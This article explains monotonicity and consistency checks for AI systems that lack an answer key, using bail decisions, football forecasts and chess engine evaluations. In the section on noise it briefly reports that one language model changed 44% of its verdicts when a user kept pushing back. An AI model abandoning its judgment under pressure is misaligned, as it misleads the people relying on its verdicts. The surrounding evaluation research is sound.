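# Monotonicity checks and adversarial search for inconsistency in chess engines, forecasting models and bail decisions

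## What a monotonicity check is and why it needs no answer key

A monotonicity check is a test for systems whose individual answers nobody can grade as right or wrong. The tester changes an input in a way that should push the verdict in one direction, runs the system on both versions, and checks whether the verdict moved in the opposite direction. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) gave GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model from OpenAI, short descriptions of defendants and asked whether each should be released on bail. In one case the model refused release, but approved it when the researchers added one more offence to the file and changed nothing else.

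A reader with no opinion on whether this defendant belongs in jail can still see that the two answers cannot both be right, because if the longer record merits release, so does the shorter one. The reader can see this without the ground truth, which is the correct answer to a question, whether or not anyone knows it. Most testing of AI systems depends on the ground truth, because the tester marks each answer against a key and reports a score. A monotonicity check is a kind of consistency check, which compares a system's answers to related inputs instead of marking one answer.

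### Where the answer key is missing

A chess engine gives each position an evaluation, a number for who stands better and by how much. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, uses a scale from −1 (the player to move loses) to 1 (that player wins), with 0 for a draw. Anyone can see whether an engine wins its games, but it is much harder to tell whether −0.2 was the right number for one position in the middle of a game. The best engines outplay every human, so a grandmaster who disagrees with one is more likely to be wrong than the engine is. A stronger engine could check the evaluation, but there is no stronger engine to check the strongest one. In principle, the correct answer is the result when both sides play perfectly, but for most positions nobody can calculate it.

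A forecasting question about 2035 has no answer key until 2035, which is too late for someone who must decide now whether to rely on the model. Even then, one outcome is weak evidence of whether a single probability was reasonable. A 30% forecast may have been sound given the evidence, even if the event then happened.

When a judge denies bail for fear that a defendant will commit another crime, nobody learns whether he would have, so outcomes are known only for the defendants whom judges release. Even with complete outcomes, people would disagree about which decisions are right, especially once fairness counts alongside accuracy. Fluri and colleagues point to appeal courts as evidence of how often people disagree.

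Chess is the only one of the three areas where the machine is clearly better than the people judging it, and this was already true when Fluri and colleagues ran their tests in 2023. They also tested forecasting and law because almost all the superhuman systems available played games, and they thought the language models of the time probably forecast worse than people. The bail and forecasting experiments are therefore evidence about how to test a system without an answer key, and only indirectly about systems that exceed human ability.

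### The general form

Fluri and colleagues put the reasoning in a form that covers all of these cases. Take some inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$. A consistency rule consists of a condition $P$ on the inputs and a condition $Q$ on the answers, together with the claim that

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow Q(y_1, \dots, y_n).$$

A system $f$ that always answered correctly would satisfy $Q$ whenever the inputs satisfied $P$. So the tester puts the system's answers where the unknown correct ones stood, and checks whether

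$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \Rightarrow Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)).$$

A violation is a set of related inputs that meets $P$ while the system's answers fail $Q$. A person must be able to verify both conditions, and the test does not use the $y$ values.

Their illustration is a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup. That forecast sets a floor for another one, the chance that Argentina survives the group stage. Here $P$ is the fact that no team can win the cup without surviving the group stage, and $Q$ is the requirement that the probability of winning be no higher than the probability of surviving. The arithmetic behind $Q$ is short:

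$$\Pr(\text{win}) = \Pr(\text{survive}) \times \Pr(\text{win} \mid \text{survive}) \le \Pr(\text{survive}),$$

because the last factor is at most 1. A model that answers 50% for the cup and 40% for the group stage has broken the rule, and a tester could establish this three years before the first match without knowing anything about the Argentine squad.

A check depends on a claim about the correct answers, which the tester has to defend from knowledge of the subject. The check is sound if the claim holds without exception, so that every violation reveals an error. Fluri and colleagues kept mainly to sound checks and accepted that they would find fewer errors as a result. Whether a check is sound can depend on how the question is worded. Earlier researchers had asked people and language models whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years. Fluri and colleagues asked about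 bail instead, because it is plainly unfair to grant someone bail for having a worse record. The true chance of reoffending, however, might conceivably fall once someone has passed a certain number of crimes. They thought this unlikely, but because it was possible, a violation of a rule about reoffending would not necessarily be an error.

A year earlier, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues (2022) had built nearly the same structure into Nomos, a small specification language described in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*. One of their examples uses data from COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely offenders are to commit new crimes. The test program copies a person's record and adds between one and ten felonies to the copy. If the copy has more than 20 felonies, the program discards it and tries again. Otherwise it runs the model on both records and requires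 that the predicted risk (low, medium or high) be no lower for the copy than for the original. The limit of 20 and the construction of the copy correspond to $P$, and the final comparison corresponds to $Q$.

The "k" in their title is the number of runs needed to check a rule. A tester can check "A bank should refuse a loan to a person with no income" with one run. Checking "If the bank refuses a loan and the applicant's income then falls, it should still refuse" takes two. Two-run rules are the useful ones when no answer key exists, because they apply to every applicant, not just the few whose correct answer is obvious.

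### Which inputs can be ordered

In a monotonicity check, $P$ puts the inputs in order and $Q$ requires the answers to respect that order. If $x \le x'$ means that record $x'$ is at least as serious as record $x$, and $f$ is a risk score, then the check requires

$$x \le x' \Rightarrow f(x) \le f(x').$$

The inequality between the answers is "at most", so a model that gives both records the same score passes. For quantities that can only fall, such as the men's 100-metre world record in successive years, the inequality becomes "at least".

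Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, distinguish a weak version of monotonicity, in which one feature rises between the two inputs and all the others stay fixed, from a strong version, in which the others may change in any way. In a loan model, strong monotonicity in income means that an applicant with a higher income never gets a smaller loan, whatever her debts. Few rules about people hold in the strong version, and most writers use "monotonicity" to mean the weak one.

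A learned model can easily break even the weak version. Sharma and Wehrheim give a toy table of five bank customers in which longer contracts never go with smaller loans, and a decision tree (a model that sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions) that a learning program might derive from it. The tree reproduces all five rows correctly. Yet for an applicant with an income of $30,000 and no children, it predicts a high loan at a contract length of 9 and only a medium loan at 10. The table contains no customer like this applicant, so the tree could break the rule even though the data follow it.

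Criminal records have several entries, so a natural extension is to call one record at least as serious as another when none of its entries is lower. This gives a partial order, which leaves some pairs of records unranked. For example, one defendant may have three misdemeanours and no felonies (the more serious class of offence in American law), while another has one felony and no misdemeanours. Each record is higher in one entry, so neither ranks above the other, and a model may treat either defendant more harshly without violating monotonicity.

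A tester can rank more pairs by adding assumptions. Chen and Ye (2023), in *How to Address Monotonicity for Model Risk Management?*, propose that an additional felony should always raise predicted risk at least as much as an additional misdemeanour. That ranks one felony above one misdemeanour, a pair that an entry-by-entry comparison leaves unranked. It does not rank one felony against three misdemeanours, because the rule compares offences one for one. If the tester also assumed that a felony outweighs any three misdemeanours, the test would measure the model against a debatable opinion about how serious offences are, and a violation would show only that the model's predictions conflict with that opinion. It seems better to leave such pairs unranked and test fewer pairs.

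Inputs can also be ordered by something other than a column of numbers, such as the complaints in a review. Christakis and colleagues took pairs of hotel reviews, added the complaints in one to those in the other, and required that a model not rate the longer version as more positive than the original. The extra complaints change much of the text the model reads, but it is still clear which way the rating should not move.

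Many consistency checks test for invariance, requiring the verdict to stay the same when a change should not matter. If a tester mirrors a chess position so that White gets Black's set-up and Black gets White's, the player to move has the same prospects as before, so the evaluation should not change. Rewording a fact in a legal case without altering its meaning should likewise leave the judgment unchanged. An invariance check is stricter on any given pair of inputs, since a shift in either direction counts as a failure, but the tester has to find two inputs that mean the same thing. A monotonicity check can use changes that do matter, as long as someone knows which way they should move the output. This suits bail decisions, where an extra conviction is supposed to matter. Monotonicity applied in both directions can also require equal outputs. If each of two chess positions is at least as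 good for White as the other, their evaluations must be equal.

### The same idea in software testing

Software engineers faced the problem of testing without an answer key long before anyone tested language models. They call it the test oracle problem, an oracle being any procedure that decides whether a program's output is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the problem as distinguishing correct behaviour from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. Sometimes common knowledge is enough, though it catches only obviously wrong answers. DevelopSense, a software-testing site, cites the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker for the point that a tester can often be sure a result is wrong without knowing the right one, and gives the cosine function as an example. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 is an error.

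*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) offered a way to look for wrong answers that seem plausible. It derives new test cases from those a program has apparently passed, on the assumption that errors remain. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily confirm that the route it returns is the shortest. But if every link runs both ways, the shortest route back has the same length, so the tester can swap the start and the destination and run the program again. The tester can also pick a stop along the route, run the program for the trip to that stop and the trip on from it, and check whether the two lengths add up to the original total. In the paper's demonstration, a program with a faulty line of code returned a route with a plausible length of 34. The reversed trip and the two partial trips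 together exposed the fault.

Metamorphic testing is now the general name for checking relations between the outputs of several runs when the correct output is unknown. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) notes that programmers had used equations between outputs as tests before 1998, and that Chen extended the idea to relations of any type, including inequalities. One of its examples is a monotonicity check, though it isn't called that. Adding a keyword to a web search should never increase the number of results. Google passed this test, reporting about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing". According to *Metamorphic Relation Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), the technique has become a mainstream response to the oracle problem because it has revealed many bugs in real software.

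Fluri and colleagues describe their method as an instance of metamorphic testing, and their $P$ and $Q$ differ little from the general relation that Segura and colleagues give. Fluri and colleagues claim that their focus is new because they study questions whose ground truth is beyond human knowledge, while earlier work on AI models mostly dealt with ground truth that was merely expensive to obtain. That description fits chess best, and it fits forecasting only until the date in the question arrives. The older rule about return routes follows from the definition of distance, but the bail rule that a worse record should not make release more likely is a judgment about justice that few people would dispute.

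Black-box testing uses only a system's inputs and outputs, which are enough to run any of these checks. White-box testing also uses the system's internals, such as the importance a model assigns to each fact in a legal case, to choose inputs more likely to produce a violation.

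## What a violation proves and what a pass does not

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage. A team has to survive the group stage to win, so the correct probability of winning can't be higher than the correct probability of surviving. The model's answers break this rule, so at least one of them is wrong.

The violation proves that at least one of the two football forecasts is wrong, but not which one. The cup forecast may be too high, the group-stage forecast may be too low, or both may be off. Someone who follows football might suspect both, but only from knowing the sport, not from the check. Likewise, the contradictory bail answers that GPT-3.5-turbo gave for a shorter and a longer criminal record do not show whether the defendant should go free.

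### How large the error must be

When the answers are numbers, the size of a violation sets a minimum for the size of the error. Suppose the correct answers satisfy $y_1 \le y_2$, but the system's answers $f_1$ and $f_2$ are in the wrong order, with $f_1$ larger by $d$. Let $e_1 = f_1 - y_1$ be the amount by which $f_1$ is too high, and $e_2 = y_2 - f_2$ the amount by which $f_2$ is too low. Adding the two gives

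$$e_1 + e_2 = (f_1 - f_2) + (y_2 - y_1) = d + (y_2 - y_1) \ge d,$$

because $y_2 - y_1$ is never negative. The sizes of the two errors therefore add up to at least $d$, and the larger error is at least $d/2$. The rule alone implies nothing stronger, since both correct answers might lie exactly halfway between the system's answers, and then each answer is off by $d/2$.

The bound also applies to invariance checks, where $y_1 = y_2$. If a chess engine gave a position 0.3 and its mirror image −0.3, at least one evaluation would be off by 0.3 or more. When the answers are only yes or no, the tester learns that one of them is wrong but not by how much.

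For the two football forecasts, $d$ is 0.10, so at least one is off by 0.05 or more. This bound is informative if each question has a best probability given the evidence and error is measured from that, since the best probabilities would obey the rule too. It adds nothing if error is measured from the result, because a 50% forecast is then off by 0.5 whether or not Argentina wins. Not everyone accepts that best probabilities exist, but Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, gave two arguments against inconsistent forecasts that do not assume they do.

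### What inconsistent forecasts cost

De Finetti's betting argument treats a forecast as a price. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.50, then 0.50 is the model's fair price for a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and the argument treats the model as a trader that should buy or sell the bet at that price. Suppose a model gives Argentina a probability of 0.50 of winning the cup but only 0.40 of surviving the group stage. A bettor can sell the model a bet on the cup win for 0.50 and buy from it a bet on surviving the group stage for 0.40, which leaves the bettor with 0.10 before the first match. If Argentina wins the cup, the bettor pays out 1 and collects 1. If Argentina goes out in the group stage, neither bet pays. If Argentina survives the group stage but does not win the cup, the bettor collects 1 and pays nothing. The bettor makes at least 0.10 in every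 case.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to a passing mention by Frank Ramsey and credits de Finetti with the word "incoherent" for degrees of belief that are open to such a loss. Someone can make a Dutch book against any set of prices that breaks the axioms of probability. Lehman and Kemeny separately proved the converse in 1955, that no one can make a Dutch book against prices that obey the axioms, provided that the theorem restricts which bets count. The football forecasts break the axioms because together they imply a probability of −0.10 that Argentina survives the group stage without winning the cup.

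It is less clear that this should worry a forecaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an incoherent forecaster can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bettor who notices. The bettor could even take the other side of both bets, which would guarantee the forecaster a profit. A language model that only answers questions places no bets. The bettor's guaranteed profit is more useful as a measure of how badly two forecasts conflict, and researchers have used it that way to test forecasting models.

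The other argument uses squared error, also called the Brier score, instead of a bettor. The score is the squared difference between each forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), added up over all the events. We then replace both football forecasts with 0.45, halfway between them.

| What happens to Argentina | Bettor's profit | Squared error with 0.50 and 0.40 | Squared error with 0.45 and 0.45 | Reduction |
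|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins the cup | 0.10 | 0.610 | 0.605 | 0.005 |
| Survives the group stage but does not win | 1.10 | 0.610 | 0.505 | 0.105 |
| Goes out in the group stage | 0.10 | 0.410 | 0.405 | 0.005 |

The new forecasts score better in all three cases, so a tester can say before the tournament that the model could have done better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* separates such arguments, which depend on how good the beliefs are in themselves, from betting arguments, which depend on what someone gains or loses by acting on them.

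For a violation of size $d$, moving both forecasts to the midpoint lowers the squared error by $d^2/2$ if both events happen or neither does, and by $d^2/2 + d$ if only the more likely event happens. The guaranteed improvement is therefore $d^2/2$, which shrinks quickly as violations get smaller. It is 0.125 when the forecasts are out of order by 0.50, but only 0.0002 when they are out of order by 0.02, so a count of violations does not measure how serious they are.

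Geometry explains why the midpoint has a lower squared error than the model's forecasts whichever result occurs. Each pair of forecasts can be plotted as a point, with the cup on the horizontal axis and the group stage on the vertical one. The three possible results are the corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The model's point, (0.50, 0.40), lies just outside the triangle, and the nearest point on its edge is (0.45, 0.45). Squared error is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for the actual result. For any point outside the triangle, the nearest point on the triangle is closer to all three corners.

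Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, turned this picture into a general proof. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe. They showed that under any continuous proper rule, every incoherent set of forecasts has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens, and no coherent set has an alternative that always scores at least as well. De Finetti had begun this line of work with squared error. He also proved, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) explain in *Dominating countably many forecasts*, that a forecaster who wants to avoid both a sure loss and an alternative that is sure to score better must give the same forecasts for both purposes.

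This doesn't make 0.45 a good forecast. The theorem guarantees that some coherent forecasts beat the model's, but many others may do worse. A model that gave Argentina a 0.95 chance of winning the cup and a 0.97 chance of getting through the group stage would be coherent. If Argentina went out in the group stage, that model's squared error would be about 1.84, against 0.41 for the incoherent model. Researchers have to measure whether consistent systems tend to be more accurate.

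### What a pass leaves open

The equation behind the error bound also shows which errors a monotonicity check misses. Rearranged, it becomes

$$f_1 - f_2 = (e_1 + e_2) - (y_2 - y_1).$$

A violation appears only if the two errors together exceed the true gap between the correct answers. Suppose the best estimates for Argentina were 0.15 for winning the cup and 0.80 for getting through the group stage. A model that answered 0.45 and 0.50 would be off by 0.30 on each question and still pass. Errors in the same direction offset each other, so a model that put every probability 0.10 too high would also pass. The check is most sensitive when the correct answers are close together, which is a reason to test bail decisions by adding one offence to a criminal record rather than ten.

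In the extreme case, a system can pass by giving every input the same answer. A model that denies bail to everyone never treats a worse record more leniently, so it passes every monotonicity check, and it passes every invariance check too. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the football check. It also passes the negation check that Fluri and colleagues used, which requires the chances that an event will and will not happen to add up to 1. A different kind of rule would catch this forecaster, because three rival candidates for one office cannot each have a 50% chance of winning. For the bail model, the tester could report how often the verdict moved in the expected direction as well as how often it moved in the wrong one. This would reveal a model that never reacts to anything, although even a good judge will often make the same decision when a defendant has one more offence.

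The number of flipped yes-or-no verdicts is a poor guide to how far a model's underlying scores are out of order. A bail model might compute a risk score between 0 and 1 and refuse release above 0.5. If it scores a defendant at 0.45 and a copy with a longer record at 0.10, the scores are badly out of order, but both get bail and the model passes the check. If the scores are 0.501 and 0.499, the model refuses release to the defendant with the shorter record and grants it to the one with the longer record, which looks like a blatant failure although the scores barely differ.

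A check detects more reversals when the model has more possible answers. In the bail experiment by Fluri and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes answered that it was undecided. With the model's randomness setting at zero, they counted violations for 78 of 1,560 defendants, but only 10 outright switches between yes and no. If they had counted only those switches, they would have found about one-eighth as many violations in the same model.

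A pass also covers only the inputs the tester tried. If a system breaks a rule on a fraction $p$ of all pairs, the chance of seeing no violation in $n$ random pairs is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 0.3% and $n$ at 1,000, that chance is about 5%. A system that passes on a thousand random pairs could therefore still break the rule on about three in every thousand, and the test gives no such assurance about pairs unlike those in the sample. One counterexample is enough to prove that a system breaks a rule, but proving that it obeys the rule on every input is usually infeasible. Fluri and colleagues note that it is NP-hard even to verify that small adversarial changes to an input leave a model's answer unchanged, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

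### Sound checks and complete checks

A check is complete if every error produces a violation. The constant-answer system shows that no monotonicity check is complete, so testers choose how many errors they are willing to miss. A looser rule, such as one that holds for most pairs of inputs, can expose more errors than a sound rule, but a violation then means either that one of the answers is wrong or that the pair is an exception to the rule. The expected direction can have exceptions in both chess and bail decisions.

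Fluri and colleagues expect that testers will need looser rules as systems improve and errors become rare, with people or trustworthy models reviewing the violations. But false alarms then make up a larger share of the violations. Suppose correct answers break a rule on 1 pair in 100, and the system answers those pairs correctly. If the system also makes a detectable error on 1 pair in 5, about 1 violation in 20 is a false alarm, so the tester can nearly ignore the problem. If it makes a detectable error on only 1 pair in 1,000, about 10 violations in 11 are false alarms. A loose rule can still be worth using on such a system, but most of the work will be reviewing violations.

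A sound rule can still give a wrong result when applied to the wrong pair, such as two questions that differ slightly in meaning. Fluri and colleagues had GPT-4 reword questions and filtered the results by hand, but acknowledged that they might have missed some bad ones. One of their published examples seems to have this problem. The original asks whether armed conflict between the United States and China will lead to at least 100 deaths before 2050, and one rewording asks about at least 100 "casualties", which usually include the wounded. A model that gives the reworded question a higher probability may be right, but the check would count the difference as a violation. A monotonicity check still works on this pair because every death is also a casualty, so the question about casualties should get at least as high a probability as the one about deaths.

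### Telling a violation from noise

Many language models give different answers to the same question on different runs. A model might therefore refuse bail on one record and grant it on a worse one by chance, as it might have done with two identical records. At least one of those decisions is still wrong, and the cause makes no difference to the defendant it affects. Fluri and colleagues think it fair to count random answers as inconsistent when the stakes are high. But a tester who wants to know whether the model mishandles worse records has to separate the effect of the record from the variation between runs.

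The usual way to reduce noise is to ask the identical question several times. In their forecasting tests, Fluri and colleagues asked each question three or six times and used the median answer, which removes some but not all of the noise. Their rewording test gave GPT-3.5-turbo four wordings of each question and counted a strong violation if the highest and lowest forecasts differed by more than 0.2. As a control, they gave the model one wording four times and applied the same threshold. About 31% of the questions failed the rewording test and about 6% failed the control, so noise accounts for at most about a fifth of the strong violations.

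The control is convincing because it used four answers per question, like the main test. The gap between the highest and lowest of four noisy answers tends to be wider than the gap between two, so a control with only two answers would have understated the noise. Noise is also more likely to produce a false violation when a check makes many comparisons. If each comparison has a 1% chance of showing a wrong-way change from noise alone, and a tester compares each defendant with ten altered records, the check will flag almost 10% of the defendants because of noise.

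To test monotonicity, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for quantities such as sports records in successive years and looked at the spread of six answers for each year. On some questions, a line that always moved in the right direction could pass through every year's spread, so noise might explain those violations, but on at least one question no such line existed. They consider it far too lenient to require only such a line, because a consistent forecaster's whole range of answers should move in the right direction.

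Meta's *Jagged Judges* (August 2026) gives more recent figures for this kind of noise. The researchers had nine language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI classify texts, for example as safe or unsafe. They repeated each identical query ten times, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it. The verdict changed in 1.1% of the repeats for Claude 4.6 Opus and in 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning, with the other seven models in between. Adding a random string of characters that the model was told to ignore changed between 2.4% and 11.8% of verdicts.

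The researchers suggest using such figures as a floor for judging other tests. Claude 4.6 Opus changed 44% of its verdicts when someone kept pushing back, which is so far above its floor that noise can explain very little of it. Small violation rates are harder to interpret. Two runs of an identical query are interchangeable, so noise should turn a yes into a no as often as the reverse. A monotonicity check counts only one of those directions, so its violation rate should be compared with about half the rate at which verdicts change on repeated queries, or roughly 6% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning and 0.6% for Claude 4.6 Opus. With one comparison per case, a violation rate of 5% would be strong evidence of a systematic fault in a model as steady as Claude 4.6 Opus, but hardly any evidence in one as variable as Grok-4.1 Reasoning.

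These floors do not carry over directly to other tasks. The researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline texts, and a model's verdict is more likely to change on those than on easy ones. For the half of the tasks that used a five-point scale, they counted only changes of two points or more, which lowers the rate. Some models ran at their default randomness setting because it could not be changed, so part of the difference between models may come from the settings. A tester who wants a floor for bail decisions would have to repeat the bail questions with the same model and settings as in the main test.

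## Chess: comparing an engine's evaluations of related positions

Most published consistency checks on chess engines are invariance checks. The rules of chess supply many pairs of positions that must have the same value, such as a position and its mirror image with the colours exchanged. Changes that are certain to help one side are harder to find. In *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) tried one such change, replacing one side's piece with a stronger one and requiring that the evaluation for that side not fall.

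### How engines score a position

Engines traditionally score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means one side has an advantage worth about one extra pawn. Some programs report the score from White's point of view and others from that of the player to move. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers commonly confuse the two and so record false violations.

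Stockfish, an open-source engine that has won most editions of the Top Chess Engine Championship, scores positions in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025) repeated and extended the work of Méndez and colleagues. In one example, Stockfish 15 (April 2022) searched 20 half-moves ahead from a position in a Magnus Carlsen game and scored it at +66 for White. Exchanging the colours gives Black the advantage that White had, so the score from White's side should have become −66, but Stockfish gave −217.

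The same number of centipawns can matter a great deal or hardly at all. Fluri and colleagues note that 200 and −200 are as far apart as 200 and 600, although the first pair separates a likely win from a likely loss and the second pair contains two likely wins. Méndez and colleagues dealt with this by setting two limits. A pair of scores $x$ and $y$ that should be equal passes if $|x - y|$ is below a set number of centipawns, or if

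$$\frac{|x - y|}{|x| + |y|}$$

is below a set ratio. Scores of 1,000 and 1,100 have a ratio of about 0.05, while scores of 50 and 150 have a ratio of 0.5. In the Carlsen position, 66 and 217 are 151 centipawns apart with a ratio of 0.53, so the pair fails even with limits of 100 centipawns and 0.5.

Leela Chess Zero's scale from −1 to 1 avoids the problem, because it measures the expected result of the game. If $q$ is the evaluation and $d$ the probability of a draw, the player to move wins with probability

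$$\Pr(\text{win}) = \tfrac{1}{2}(q + 1 - d).$$

If a player's evaluation is 0.2 and the chance of a draw is 40%, the player wins 40% of the time and loses 20%. The correct value is always −1, 0 or 1, so 0.2 is an estimate, like a forecast.

Both engines search future positions before returning a result. Leela examines relatively few positions and scores them with a slow but strong neural network, while Stockfish examines far more and scores them with a faster, less precise method.

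### Replacing a piece with a stronger one

Méndez and colleagues called their directional rule the "better" relation. A queen can make every move that a rook or a bishop can, and many more, so replacing either piece with a queen should never make a position worse for its owner.

The original study tested Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and reported non-negligible deviations for every relation. Martin and colleagues reran its code with the same version, looking 10 half-moves ahead. Like the original study, they found that the "better" relation produces very few violations and is the least effective of the set. The check for exchanged colours failed far more often. On the same positions, about 31% of pairs broke limits of 10 centipawns and a ratio of 0.05, and about 10% still broke limits of 100 centipawns and a ratio of 0.5. With Stockfish 16, the failure rates for exchanged colours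 were 3.7 percentage points lower on average.

The low count for the "better" relation is weak evidence that Stockfish evaluates positions well, because the correct evaluations of the two positions usually differ widely. Players traditionally count a queen as nine pawns, a rook as five and a bishop as three, so replacing a rook with a queen adds roughly 400 centipawns and replacing a bishop with one adds roughly 600. Stockfish's evaluations could both be wrong by a pawn or more and still pass the check. When the colours are exchanged, the correct evaluations are equal, so even a small error can appear as a difference.

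The rule also has exceptions. A well-known one comes from the Saavedra position, an endgame study from 1895 in which White's last pawn reaches the far side of the board. The pawn must then become another piece, and players nearly always choose a queen. If White chooses a rook instead, White has a king on c2 and a rook on c8, Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d4, and it is Black's move. White threatens mate along the edge of the board. Black can stop this by moving the rook to a4, but White's king then moves to b3, where it attacks the rook and prepares mate on c1. Black cannot meet both threats, so White wins.

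With a queen on c8, Black can draw by moving the rook to c4, where it gives check and attacks the queen. White has to capture the rook, since any other move loses the queen. Black is then stalemated, because White's king guards b1 and b2 and the queen on c4 guards a2. The same rook move fails if White has a rook on c8 instead, because after the capture White's rook on c4 does not guard a2. Black's king has to move there, and White gives mate on the next move.

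Replacing the rook on c8 with a queen therefore lowers the correct evaluation for White from 1 to 0. An engine that evaluated both positions perfectly would violate the "better" relation, so the rule is not sound.

If a queen replaces a white rook or bishop, White can still follow any plan that worked before, with a few exceptions. The queen can copy the old piece's moves, and Black gets no new replies because the queen guards every square that the old piece guarded. The plan can fail if the queen's extra reach stalemates Black, as in the Saavedra position, or if White was hoping to be stalemated and the queen still has a move. The argument also does not cover rooks that could still castle, or knights, because a queen cannot castle or jump over other pieces.

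Stalemate is very unlikely in a crowded middle-game position, so a violation of the "better" relation there almost certainly reveals an error. Stalemate tricks are more common in endings with few pieces and in checkmate problems. The collection that Méndez and colleagues used included endings and checkmate problems, so some of the few violations may be exceptions to the relation. A tester can settle some of these cases with databases of perfect play, which exist for positions with up to seven pieces.

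### Changes that cannot hurt

The right to castle is safer to change. A player castles by moving the king and a rook together, and may do so only if neither piece has moved before. Two positions can therefore have the same pieces on the same squares and differ only in whether White may still castle. The position with the right to castle must be at least as good for White, because White can choose not to castle and Black's legal moves are the same in both.

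The argument also holds for stalemate, because castling is never a player's only legal move. A player can castle only if the adjacent square in the king's path is empty and not under attack, and the king could move to that square instead. Adding the right to castle therefore cannot turn a stalemate into a position where White has to move.

This rule follows from the laws of chess. Neither Méndez and colleagues nor Fluri and colleagues tested it. It would probably be more sensitive than the "better" relation, since the right to castle is usually worth much less than the difference between a rook and a queen, and late in a game it may be worth nothing. For the same reason, many violations would be tiny, and a tester would need to set a minimum size for counting them.

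Another directional rule follows from the meaning of an evaluation. The correct value of a position for the player to move is the value of the best move available. If $v(s)$ is the value of position $s$ and $v(s, a)$ is the same player's value after move $a$, then

$$v(s) = \max_a v(s, a) \ge v(s, a).$$

A correct evaluation already assumes that the mover will play the best move, so no move can improve it for the mover. A tester could check this for any legal move in any position. Two of the checks that Fluri and colleagues ran use the special cases where the evaluation should stay the same, which are when the mover plays the best move and when the mover has only one legal move.

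### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran release 0.29 of Leela with 400 nodes per evaluation, which is enough for superhuman play. They switched off the features that make its evaluations vary between runs, so random noise has almost no effect on the results.

In the forced-move check, the player has only one legal move, for example because the king is in check and has a single escape square. Playing that move doesn't change the likely result. Leela always scores from the perspective of the player to move, so the score should change sign and keep its size. The recommended-move check applies the same test to the move that Leela considers strongest. Fluri and colleagues expected a small drift in this check, since a game becomes less uncertain as it nears its end, and they did not treat small differences as failures. The mirroring check swaps the two players' set-ups.

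The fourth check rotates or reflects the whole board. It works only for positions without pawns or castling rights, because pawns move in one direction and castling requires particular squares. Each such position has seven other versions, and all eight should receive the same evaluation. The researchers recorded the largest difference between these evaluations.

For the first three checks, the researchers took 400,000 middle-game positions from master-level games. Among other conditions, each position had to come after move 15 and have at least ten pieces on the board. They avoided openings and endings because players and computers have already studied those heavily. The board-symmetry checks needed positions without pawns, which are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 of them at random. Each player had the same four pieces, for a total of eight, one more than the databases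 of perfect play cover.

| Check on Leela | Positions | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board symmetries | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Most of the differences are small. If the chance of a draw stays the same, a change of 0.05 moves the estimated chance of winning by 2.5 percentage points. A change of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win, and Leela's evaluation changed by that much on about 180 of the 200,000 positions in the symmetry check. In one of the worst cases from Fluri and colleagues, rotating or mirroring the board changed the player's estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points.

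The symmetry check has more chances to find a violation than mirroring does, because it compares eight versions of each position instead of two. This does not explain the whole difference. On average, each of the seven new versions must differ from the original by more than 0.05 on at least 2.9% of positions, about seven times the rate for mirroring. The unusual positions probably also contribute, because Leela learned by playing against itself, and games rarely reach a board with four pieces on each side and no pawns.

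Leela's very low rate of inconsistency under mirroring may also come from the way the programmers encoded the board. If the neural network receives every board from the perspective of the player to move, a position and its mirrored version give it nearly the same input. Passing this check would then not show that the network had learned to treat White and Black alike.

### The move Re8

In one position from a master-level game, Leela failed the recommended-move check. With Black to move, it recommended the rook move Re8 and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. When Fluri and colleagues played the move and ran the engine on the new position, the estimate fell to 0%, because Re8 is a blunder that lets White force mate.

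The two figures contradict each other. Leela's evaluation of a position is defined as its evaluation of the best move it finds there, which here was Re8, so the 68% was already an estimate of Black's chances after Re8. The figures would conflict even if Black had missed a winning move by playing Re8.

Here a person can also find out which figure is wrong by playing through White's mating attack. That isn't possible with the conflicting football forecasts before the tournament. The check is still useful because someone first has to find the position. A strong player could confirm the mate once shown it, but would hardly search 400,000 positions for moves that a superhuman engine had misjudged.

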